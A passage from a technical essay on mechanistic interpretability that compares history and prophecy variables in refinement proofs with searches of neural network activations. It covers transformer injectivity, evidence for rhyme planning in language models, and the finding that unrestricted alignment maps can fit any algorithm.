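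In a run where v1 is true and v2 is false, the answer is no. If we change only v1 in the algorithm, both variables are false and the answer becomes yes. If we change only h, the network's answer is still no, because a history variable never affects the system it records. The map now gives v1 = false and v2 = true, so changing h alone corresponds to changing both of the algorithm's variables, which leaves its answer the same.

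To change v1 alone, we must change both h and y. If we flip y whenever v1 differs between the base and source inputs, the network's answer matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But the intervention reads from the record and writes to the answer, and the researcher supplied the connection between them. The intervention would work equally well on a network that never computed v1, so the perfect score is not evidence that the network uses v1. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar false connection between two directions in a network's own activations.

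It is better to look for v1 where the network computes it. In the definition Sutter and colleagues use, an abstraction map takes the activations of all layers together as input, so it can match v1 to neurons in the first layer and y to the output, and the last layer doesn't have to hold v1. An interchange intervention on those first-layer neurons also uses a record of the past, the activations saved from the source input, but here the network computes the new answer from them.

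### When activations determine the input

If the function from inputs to a layer's activations is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activations, then the activations determine the input. They also determine everything the network has done so far, because a forward pass is deterministic. The network is then a forest in Lynch and Vaandrager's sense, and a history variable can't add any information. In principle, we could compute v1 from the activations by recovering the input and comparing x1 with x2.

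*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that many parts of a transformer are not injective on their own. For example, one common kind of normalization shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard mean and spread, so it gives almost the same result for (1, 2) as for (2, 4). But a language model receives only sequences of tokens, and possibly no two of these sequences produce the same activations.

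Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that such collisions have probability zero. Their theorem covers transformers in which each token position can use only itself and earlier positions. It says that any two different texts, up to a fixed maximum length, almost surely give different activations at the last token of the final layer. The proof has four steps:

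1. Fix two different texts, and consider the distance between their last-token states as the network's weights vary. If every part of the network is sufficiently smooth (real-analytic), the squared distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. Rule out the first alternative by finding one choice of weights that separates the texts. If they differ at an earlier token, for example, one can make an attention head copy that token to the last position.
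3. Random initial weights have probability zero of falling in a set with no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the exceptional sets for all pairs together still have no volume.
4. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore almost surely doesn't create a collision either.

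The theorem allows for deliberately constructed exceptions. For instance, if two tokens have the same initial representation, the network can't distinguish them. The theorem also excludes functions with sharp corners, such as the ReLU in the hand-built network.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained language models, counting two last-token states as a collision if the distance between them was below 0.000001. They found none among the roughly 5 billion pairs formed from 100,000 texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. In a harder test on two smaller models, they took the ten texts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

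They also recovered inputs in practice, using an algorithm that takes the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activations, then repeats this for each later position. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per text on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a text efficiently from the last token's activations alone, although by their theorem those activations determine the text.

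They conclude that a layer still contains the information when a search for some property of the input fails, and that injectivity gives causal analysis a sound foundation. The first conclusion follows if we ignore rounding. The second needs care, because an injective layer determines every property of the input, including ones the network never uses. Being able to compute v1 from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network computed it.

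### Present but hard to extract

The equality task shows how hard it can be to extract a value from an injective layer. In their 2025 work on alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through trained three-layer networks and found no two with the same activations. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They then estimated the smallest distance between two inputs at each stage, by comparing all the inputs with a random 10,000 of them:

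| Stage | Inputs with the same v1 and v2 | Inputs that differ in v1 or v2 |
|---|---|---|
| input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The second distance is about twice the first at the input and about 45 times the first by the third layer. The network keeps all the tested inputs distinct, but it pushes inputs much closer together if the algorithm would treat them alike. In principle, one could still recover x1 from an exact copy of the activations, but searches for x1 as a variable that controls the answer scored close to chance.

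A history variable for x1 would therefore add no information here, but it would make x1 much easier to read. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* calls a model invertible if an inverse can be found in practice. By this standard, a network can still contain a value that a researcher can no longer recover.

### The effect of rounding

The injectivity theorem applies to activations that are exact real numbers, but computers round them. Each state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, the last token has at most 2^65,536 possible states. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more texts of 3,900 tokens than there are states. Some of those texts must therefore produce the same state, although nobody may ever find two that do.

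Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested how much rounding it takes to produce collisions on ordinary text. The 100,000 source texts produced no collisions in several Llama and Qwen models, either at 16 bits or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

A simple bound explains this pattern. If the two closest states are a distance m apart and rounding moves each by less than m/2, it can't make them identical, but larger movements may. The 4-bit test was also deliberately crude. It used one scale for a whole layer, so a few very large activations could make the rounding steps coarse for all the others.

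Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded a model's weights to 4 bits. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still take many values, whereas rounding the activations merges nearby states.

Some texts produce nearly identical states even without such coarse rounding. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared sequences that differ only in how many times the last token repeats. They proved that the last token's final states become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, provided that the network's information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the states for two strings of ones that differed in length by one digit were almost indistinguishable at 16-bit precision after about 50 tokens. In a related copying task, adding a comma after every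 third digit kept the states well apart.

This is consistent with the search that found no collisions among 5 billion pairs, because long runs of one repeated token are rare in ordinary text. The network as a whole may still have the count, since the longer string has one more token position and its stored activations therefore differ. But the next token depends on the last token's final state, and an algorithm that holds the exact count there may need a record that the rounded state no longer contains.

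### Values that later layers change or ignore

A search can also miss a value because later layers represent it differently. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested this by adding a vector a tenth the typical size of the activations at that depth to the residual stream at 10% of token positions, then tracking how later layers changed it. It compared several kinds of direction, including "working-state" directions, along which the activations vary most, excluding directions that feed the final output directly. Later layers changed the working-state directions more than any other kind at seven of the eight depths tested. A map that finds v1 along one direction in layer 5 may therefore fail in layer 10 even if v1 is still there, so it makes sense to search again at layer 10 before assuming that the network has lost v1.

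In other cases the network never represents a distinction clearly. *TIDE* (2026) examines pairs of sentences that differ in a single token, using a billion-parameter language model. For some pairs of tokens, the activations stayed close together at every depth except the last few layers. Rare tokens are especially likely to have this problem, because training leaves their initial representations small and noisy. The paper proposes a separate memory that gives the network the identity of the token it is processing, regardless of context. This memory preserves part of the input, as a history variable would, but it isn't a history variable because the network uses it to compute its answer.

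Conversely, a value can stay in the residual stream after the network has finished using it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies small transformers that sort lists. In these networks, the first attention operation writes its result to the stream, and the next component reads it and writes its own result. The experiment deleted the attention result immediately after that component had read it, so that no later part of the network could use it.

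In each of the 17 networks that sort in two stages, at least 98.5% of predictions stayed the same, and the average was 99.9%. A search of an unaltered network's later layers could still find the attention result, although it has almost no further effect on the answer. Like a history variable, it records an earlier step without influencing later ones, but here the record is in the network's own activations.

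## What would a prophecy variable mean in a search of neural network activations?

In a refinement proof, a prophecy variable supplies a choice that S2 has already made and S1 has not. Whether a network has any choices left to make depends on what we count as a run. A single forward pass leaves none open, but generating a text involves a new choice at every token. (As before, the comparison with refinement is reasoning from the definitions, not a finding of the studies of language models.)

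### A single forward pass

Once a network has received its input, each layer's activations determine the next layer's, through to the answer. Lynch and Vaandrager call an automaton a backward forest if exactly one maximal execution starts from each state.

When S1 has this form, a history variable is always enough. We can relate each state of S1 to every state of S2 that can still produce the rest of S1's trace. If S1 steps from s′ to s, any S2 state related to s′ can produce that step's external action and everything that follows, so it can reach a state related to s. The relation is therefore a forward simulation. A prediction could help only if S2 makes a choice that has to fit the input before the input arrives, because the input is the only thing the network doesn't determine.

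We can still define a variable p that holds the final answer from the first layer onward. It adds no information, since we can compute it by running the remaining layers. But a researcher who reads the answer from an early layer should check whether the map itself is computing what the remaining layers would compute.

In the hand-built network for the equality task, for example, the first layer only measures how much each pair of objects differs. A linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold, can't read the answer there. To give "no" when only one pair differs, its weights must let either difference alone bring the total below the threshold. Two differences then lower the total further, but the answer should be "yes". A probe with its own hidden layer can read the answer, but only by making the comparison that the network makes later.

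Ma and Rui (2026) add in *Where's the Plan?* that a flexible enough probe can score well just by memorizing its training labels. Flexible alignment maps raise the same problem for interventions.

### Sampling leaves choices open

A language model writes a text in many forward passes. Each pass gives a probability for every next token, and a program outside the network picks a token and appends it to the text. If the program always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines the whole text. If it draws tokens at random, the model's state before a line of verse doesn't determine how the line will end.

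Suppose two systems, S1 and S2, must continue "His hunger was" with a line that ends in "rabbit" or "habit". S2 picks the last word first, each with probability 1/2. If it has picked "rabbit", it next writes "like" with probability 3/4 and "a" with probability 1/4. If it has picked "habit", these probabilities are reversed. S1 writes "like" or "a" with probability 1/2 each, and picks the last word only when it gets there. After "like" it picks "rabbit" with probability 3/4, and after "a" it picks "habit" with probability 3/4.

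| Next word | Last word | S2: plan × next word | S1: next word × last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| like | rabbit | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| like | habit | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| a | rabbit | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| a | habit | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |

You can't tell the two systems apart by sampling, however many samples you take. In both, "like" comes before "rabbit" three times as often as it comes before "habit", so even a strong correlation between earlier words and the rhyme doesn't show that a system picked the rhyme first.

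As with the display of ten arbitrary values, no refinement mapping from S1 to S2 exists, because it would have to assign a single plan to S1's state before the line. Adding a prophecy variable p makes a mapping possible. The variable starts as "rabbit" or "habit", S1 may end the line only with the word in p, and the mapping copies p into S2's plan. Abadi and Lamport describe this as modifying S1 so that it makes the choice sooner. The change is harmless in a proof about visible behavior, but if we took the proof as evidence about the model's internals, we would wrongly conclude that the model uses the planning algorithm.

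A transformer also can't store a random choice before the program makes it. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, its activations at the start of the line depend only on the text so far. If the same prompt leads sometimes to "rabbit" and sometimes to "habit", the activations are the same in both cases, and no map can determine from them which word will come. The activations may still favor one word, or represent both.

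### Decoding a future token is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore define planning by what a representation causes. A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output the word more than one token later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

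Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting this representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only. The model can write "is" without representing which city comes next, so the representation of Austin probably didn't cause it to write "is".

Earlier researchers mostly looked for information about the future without testing its effects. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, Koyena Pal and colleagues decoded future tokens from models' activations in 2023 but didn't call this planning. Others decoded the topic of the next paragraph or properties of the coming response, and took this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that requires no planning.

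In ordinary text, this information fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on passages from a large text collection to predict the token that a model would write a given number of tokens ahead. Accuracy fell steadily, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

Rhyming couplets seem to offer a better test, because the first line constrains a word that comes much later, but this constraint also makes the results harder to interpret. If the first line ends in "fright", the second should end in the same sound. A probe that detects this sound at the end of the first line may therefore be detecting a record of what the model just read, which would correspond to a history variable in a refinement proof. A prophecy variable could be needed for the choice between rhyming words, such as "night" and "light".

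### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 Anthropic study. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model with a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce part of the model's computation using features. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, and most are inactive on any given input.

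Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, as Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The intervention therefore changed both the rhyming word and the words before it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires.

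*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives further details of the original study. In the carrot poem, steering changed the last word only when applied at the newline token. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some plans or because the model doesn't always plan.

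### Where other models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui looked for the same mechanism in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline predicted it clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line.

They then tested whether the models use this information. They took two prompts whose first lines end in different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. The table gives the share of continuations that took on the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the activations of all layers at that position:

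| Model | Last word of line 1 replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depends on the newline. In that model, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only this route, 57% of continuations took on the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the newline in the most effective single layer. The other models get the rhyme from the last word itself, although in some of them a probe can also read it at the newline.

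These experiments show where Gemma-3-27B records the rhyme and that later text depends on that record. But they don't show that the model picks a particular word before writing the line, because any word with the new sound counted as a success. A model that carries only the sound to the newline and picks the word at the end of the line would give the same results.

Jacopin tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and didn't find a plan at the newline in any of them. One experiment shows how the effect of an intervention can be mistaken for planning. Jacopin added a feature for a new word at the newline and let Gemma 2 2B write the whole next line. The steering didn't redirect the rhyme. It only made the new word the next token, so the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples.

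Another of Jacopin's experiments used no transcoder, so missing features can't explain its result. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the newline's activations from one to the other at every layer. The fourth line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the intervention. The design could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The activations at the two newlines differed, so the newline holds some information about the rhyme word that the model doesn't use for the rhyme. Jacopin considers the experiment's result a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, not a refutation of it.

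### Whether earlier words prepare for the rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average difference between the activations of lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, then added this difference at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's.

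A changed rhyme at the last word could mean only that steering altered the model's record of what it read. Changes to the earlier words in the line are better evidence that the model prepares for the rhyme. When steered toward "-ight", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". To measure this preparation, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining text. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

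Hanna and Ameisen obtained a weaker result with Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% correct rhymes without steering. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the steered model had to supply only the last word, it produced the new rhyme equally often after the words from the steered line and after those from the original.

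The two tests measure different things, which may explain why their results disagree. Even slight preparation in the second line can affect the rhyme when the first line is deleted, but when the first line is present and the steering is still on, the model has a much stronger source for the rhyme and may not need any preparation. Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of the Qwen models also suggests that these models plan little in couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

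A model could produce either result without having settled on one word. System S1 from the table of probabilities, which has no plan, also writes "like" more often before "rabbit". A model can prepare for a rhyme by favoring words that keep several good endings available.

### Planning for an answer the prompt doesn't contain

Other tasks avoid the problem that the first line already contains the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and the model needs some information about the noun to write "an" instead of "a". Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

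That model had features for "accountant" at the word "is". Removing such features made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features work partly through features that make the right article more likely. This meets both of their conditions, but "accountant" comes only two words after "is".

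Nainani and colleagues looked for planning at any distance in Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as a plan only if it promoted a future token and suppressing the feature removed that token from the output, changed the next token, and changed at least one token in between. They excluded future tokens that already appeared in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to them.

On the carrot poem, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." and no feature met the criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only when "habit" was the next word. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even from one token to the next. In one case, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second entry, which has index 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens before the "1". With this feature suppressed, the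 model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1", and failed the problem's test.

### Several options at once

In the carrot poem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time. A function would have to map this state to a single plan, but a backward simulation can relate it to both plans. So can the forward-backward simulations of Lynch and Vaandrager, which relate states to sets of states. If the state of S1 includes the text so far, only one past leads to each state, and a backward simulation is enough. A recurrent network whose state has lost part of the text may need a forward-backward simulation.

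A set of options doesn't show how likely each one is. In the table of probabilities, both plans are possible before the next word and still possible after "like", so the set stays the same even though "rabbit" has become three times as likely as "habit".

Hasuo, in *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations*, extends both kinds of simulation to systems that choose at random. A simulation is then a function f that gives each state x of S1 a weight f(x)(y) for every state y of S2, where the weights for each x add up to at most 1. Write c(x)(a, x′) for the probability that S1 outputs a and goes from x to x′, and d(y)(a, y′) for the corresponding probability in S2. The step condition for a backward simulation from S1 to S2 is that, for all x, a and y′,

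Σₓ′ c(x)(a, x′) · f(x′)(y′) ≤ Σᵧ f(x)(y) · d(y)(a, y′).

Similar conditions apply to the start and the end of a run. If they all hold, no finite, completed output is more probable in S1 than in S2.

In the example, let f give each plan a weight of 1/2 at the start. After "like", let it give "rabbit" 3/4 and "habit" 1/4. For the output "like" and the plan "rabbit", the left side is the probability that S1 writes "like" times the new weight, or 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The right side is the old weight times the probability that S2 writes "like" given the plan "rabbit", which is also 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

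The two sides are equal because the new weights come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The weights are the probabilities an ideal observer would give to S2's hidden states after reading the text so far. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. No prophecy variable is needed to predict the plan, because f records only how likely each plan is.

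Hasuo's framework doesn't cover systems that combine random choices with choices that have no probabilities, such as a user's choice of prompt, so here it applies only to one prompt at a time. Its completeness result differs from Lynch and Vaandrager's. When no output is more probable in S1 than in S2, there is always a backward simulation from S1 to some intermediate system and a forward simulation from that system to S2. Hasuo leaves open whether the opposite order, as in a forward-backward simulation, is always possible.

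A probabilistic simulation has the same weakness as a prophecy variable if we use it as evidence about a network. We computed the weights 3/4 and 1/4 from the text, without looking at any activations, and we could do the same for any model with the right output probabilities.

A search of the activations therefore has to show that the network itself holds the weights. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with known hidden states, and computed the correct belief state for every sequence. A linear map recovered these belief states from the transformers' activations, though in some cases it needed activations from several layers. The belief states also contained information about the future beyond the next token. But decoding the belief states doesn't show that the transformers use them to produce their outputs.

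In the carrot poem, suppressing one of two active options led the model to write a line suited to the other. This is some evidence that the activations at the newline held weights for both options and that later words depended on those weights. Researchers could test this more fully by changing the weights gradually and sampling many lines at each setting. The frequencies of the rhyme and of the words leading up to it should then change together, by the amounts the probabilistic algorithm predicts.

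## Can any neural network be mapped to any algorithm?

To test whether a network holds a plan, a record or any other variable, researchers search for an alignment map. The result depends on which maps they allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the network, if any invertible map is allowed, a perfect one exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. A perfect map gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, even for algorithms that the network doesn't use.

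### The five assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

- Countable inputs. One can put all possible inputs in a list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts and of images with a fixed resolution, but not of arbitrary real numbers.
- Injective layers. The activations of every layer determine the input.
- Reachable answers. For every layer and every answer, some activations make the remaining layers prefer that answer to all others. No input has to produce these activations.
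- Matching order. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which. Every layer also has at least one neuron to spare.
- A correct network. Without interventions, the network solves the task.

The evidence on injectivity discussed earlier supports the second assumption for transformers, but the small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand violates it. The third assumption can fail in language models, because some tokens may never be the most likely output, whatever the final state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

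### How to build the map

A small case shows how the proof works. If each of the four objects in the equality task is 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs. We number them from 0 to 15 by reading the four objects as a binary number, so 0, 0, 0, 1 is number 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 is number 12. Suppose a network solves the task and has a layer of two neurons that produces a different pair of activations for each input. We want to match v1, the result of comparing x1 with x2, to part of this layer.

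For ordinary states, let the alignment map send the activations for input n to the coordinates (n, n). We assign the first coordinate to v1 and leave the second unassigned. To read v1, we recover the input from the first coordinate and compare x1 with x2 ourselves.

If input 1 is the base and input 12 is the source, replacing the first coordinate gives (12, 1). No ordinary state has these coordinates, so we can choose which activations they stand for. The algorithm takes v1 = true from the source and x3 ≠ x4 from the base, so it outputs no. We pick activations that no input produces and that lead the network to output no, and we let (12, 1) stand for them. There are 16 × 15 = 240 mixed pairs like this one. If we pick different activations for each, the map is invertible on all the states we need and IIA is 100%.

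The same layer also fits the algorithm that only copies x1. That algorithm takes x1 = 1 from the source and the other three objects, 0, 0, 1, from the base, so the objects in each pair differ and the answer is yes. We let (12, 1) stand for activations that lead to yes. The map is a lookup table of answers that we found by running the algorithm, like the mapping that Lamport and Merz read from a complete behavior of S2.

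The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer:

1. Only countably many states can arrive at a layer, even after every possible earlier intervention. There are uncountably many real numbers, so we can choose coordinates such that any two of these states differ in every coordinate.
2. Each coordinate then identifies the whole state. Because the layers are injective, it also determines the values of all the algorithm's variables up to that point. The spare coordinate preserves the values of earlier variables when an intervention replaces the others.
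3. After an intervention, the mixed coordinates determine the answer the algorithm would give. Some activations lead the network to that answer, and since the network is continuous, so do all activations close enough to them. That makes uncountably many, of which only countably many are in use, so there is always an unused choice.
4. Finally, we extend the map to an invertible function on all possible activations.

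The assumption that the network solves the task covers runs without interventions, in which the map can't affect the answer.

### Comparison with refinement

Lynch and Vaandrager proved something similar for refinement: a forest refines to a deterministic specification without any added variable if the specification has all the forest's finite traces. Setting the two results side by side gives the following correspondence (which is reasoning from the definitions, not a published result):

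| Assumption about the network | Counterpart for refinement |
|---|---|
| injective layers | S1 is a forest |
| correct network | S2 has the finite traces of S1 |
| matching order | S2 is deterministic |
| countable inputs | none |
| reachable answers | none |

In both injective layers and forests, the present state determines the past. The third row needs explaining, because an algorithm with hidden steps isn't deterministic in Lynch and Vaandrager's sense. But suppose we fix which layer computes each variable and count each layer's completion as an external action. The trace then consists of the input and the number of completed layers, which together determine the algorithm's state. The refinement recovers the input from the activations and runs the algorithm to the same point, as our map did for ordinary states.

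The last two assumptions have no counterpart in refinement because a refinement only has to cover ordinary runs. An alignment map must also assign activations to every mixed state, so there must be enough unused activations that lead to the right answers.

This comparison also explains why a guaranteed map helps in verification but is a problem in interpretability. In verification, a mapping exists only if S1 implements S2, so finding one proves that it does. A completeness theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a mapping can be found whenever S1 implements S2. In interpretability, the question is which of several correct algorithms the network uses. A perfect map exists from the network to each of them, so finding one is not evidence for any particular algorithm.

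### Experiments with more powerful maps

The theorem leaves open whether anyone can find such maps in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiment of Geiger, Wu and colleagues with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are and matches variables to individual neurons. The linear map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. The nonlinear map is a neural network designed to be easy to invert.

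The network was the same size as before and had an accuracy above 99%. Each object was a list of four random numbers. The search for each map used 1,280,000 interventions, and a separate set of 10,000 measured its IIA:

| Map | Algorithms that compute v1 and v2, or only v1 | Algorithm that copies x1 |
|---|---|---|
| identity | generally the lowest IIA | about 50% |
| linear | IIA much lower in layer 3 | about 50% |
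| nonlinear | near 100% in every layer | about 50% |

With linear maps, the first layer appears to represent the comparisons in a form that the third layer no longer has, but this difference disappears with nonlinear maps.

For the algorithm that copies x1, IIA stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the theorem suggests a perfect map should exist for it too. To find out why, the researchers measured IIA on the interventions used in the search and found it was no higher than 55%. When they searched with only 1,000 interventions, IIA on those interventions rose above 99%. They concluded that the nonlinear map was too small to fit the complicated function the proof describes.

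The low score also shows that a nonlinear map of limited size can still distinguish between some algorithms, since the same kind of map fitted the other two. The distinction was less clear partway through the network's training, when nonlinear maps also partly fitted the copying algorithm, especially in the third layer. This fit later faded.

The most complex nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained, randomly initialized networks for the algorithm that computes v1 and v2. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they don't solve the task. But the map determines which activations each altered state receives, so the search can produce a map that makes the comparisons in place of the network.

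### Networks with a known algorithm

In the equality task, nobody knows for certain which algorithm the trained network uses. A further experiment avoids this problem. The task is to compute

((x1 = x2) and (x3 = x4)) or ((x3 = x4) and (x5 = x6)).

One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes the two expressions in the outer parentheses and joins them with "or". Another, And-Or, computes whether x3 = x4, computes separately whether x1 = x2 or x5 = x6, and joins the results with "and". Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained one network for each algorithm. They got each network to use its algorithm by training it to give the right answers after interchange interventions on chosen neurons in the second layer.

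For the And-Or-And network, identity and linear maps gave perfect IIA for And-Or-And from the second layer on, and only about 75% for And-Or. For the And-Or network, they gave perfect IIA for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And, so the simple maps identified the right algorithm in both cases. Nonlinear maps removed almost all of the difference in the first network and gave perfect IIA for both algorithms in the second. This is the clearest evidence against unrestricted maps, because the researchers knew which algorithm they had trained each network to use.

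### Language models and unfamiliar names

The same problem appears in language models. In indirect object identification, a model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and must continue it with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers looked for this variable in the middle layer of each of four Pythia models, a family of open language models. Only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task.

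With a nonlinear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and a linear map came close only once training was complete.

So as the model learns the task, simpler maps start to work. This suggests that we should look at how complex a map has to be, as well as its IIA. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition that this result supports linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may be doing some of the task itself.

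One reply to the theorem is that its map is an extreme case of overfitting, because it stores an answer for every intervention. Nothing guarantees that a search on limited data would find such a map, or that the map it found would work on new inputs. Another test on the language models supports this reply. The main experiment measured IIA on new sentences that reused names from the search. When the researchers used different names for the search and the test, they found no map that worked for the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a nonlinear map still gave perfect IIA and a linear one did reasonably well.

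New names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, but new inputs don't always do this. In the equality task, every test input consists of new random numbers, yet nonlinear maps still reached over 80% on random networks. Unlike a map that has memorized names, a map that compares two lists of numbers works on new inputs.

### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output. The result can look like a variable that encodes the property and controls the output.

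They illustrate this with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They copy the model and give one layer an extra neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

Let g be the activation of the new neuron, and let n be the position along the direction that controls the verb. Suppose the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. "The man next to the counter" might give (g, n) = (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" might give (1, −0.5). The model writes "is" in both cases.

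Suppose we now rotate the activations so that the first coordinate is (g + n)/√2, halfway between the two directions. Replacing the man's value of this coordinate with the woman's adds 1 to both g and n. The new state is (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The intervention makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number, although the model never uses this coordinate.

Linear maps that can also stretch the activations make this easier. One can design such a map so that an intervention moves the base state along the steering direction by k times the difference between source and base along the separating direction. The factor k has to meet two requirements:

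- If the source and base differ in the property, the move must be long enough to change the output: kD > M. Here D is the smallest gap between the two groups of states, and M is a distance that changes the output from any ordinary state.
- If they share the property, the move must be too short to change the output: kW < G. Here W is the largest difference within a group, and G is the smallest distance from an ordinary state to the steering threshold.

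A suitable k exists whenever M/D < G/W, so a parasite feature is possible if the property separates the states into two tight groups that are far apart. The printed theorem needs one more condition, that the network already gives the algorithm's answers without interventions, because no map can change the output when the base and source are the same input. A similar result holds under stricter conditions for rotations, which can't stretch anything.

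### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

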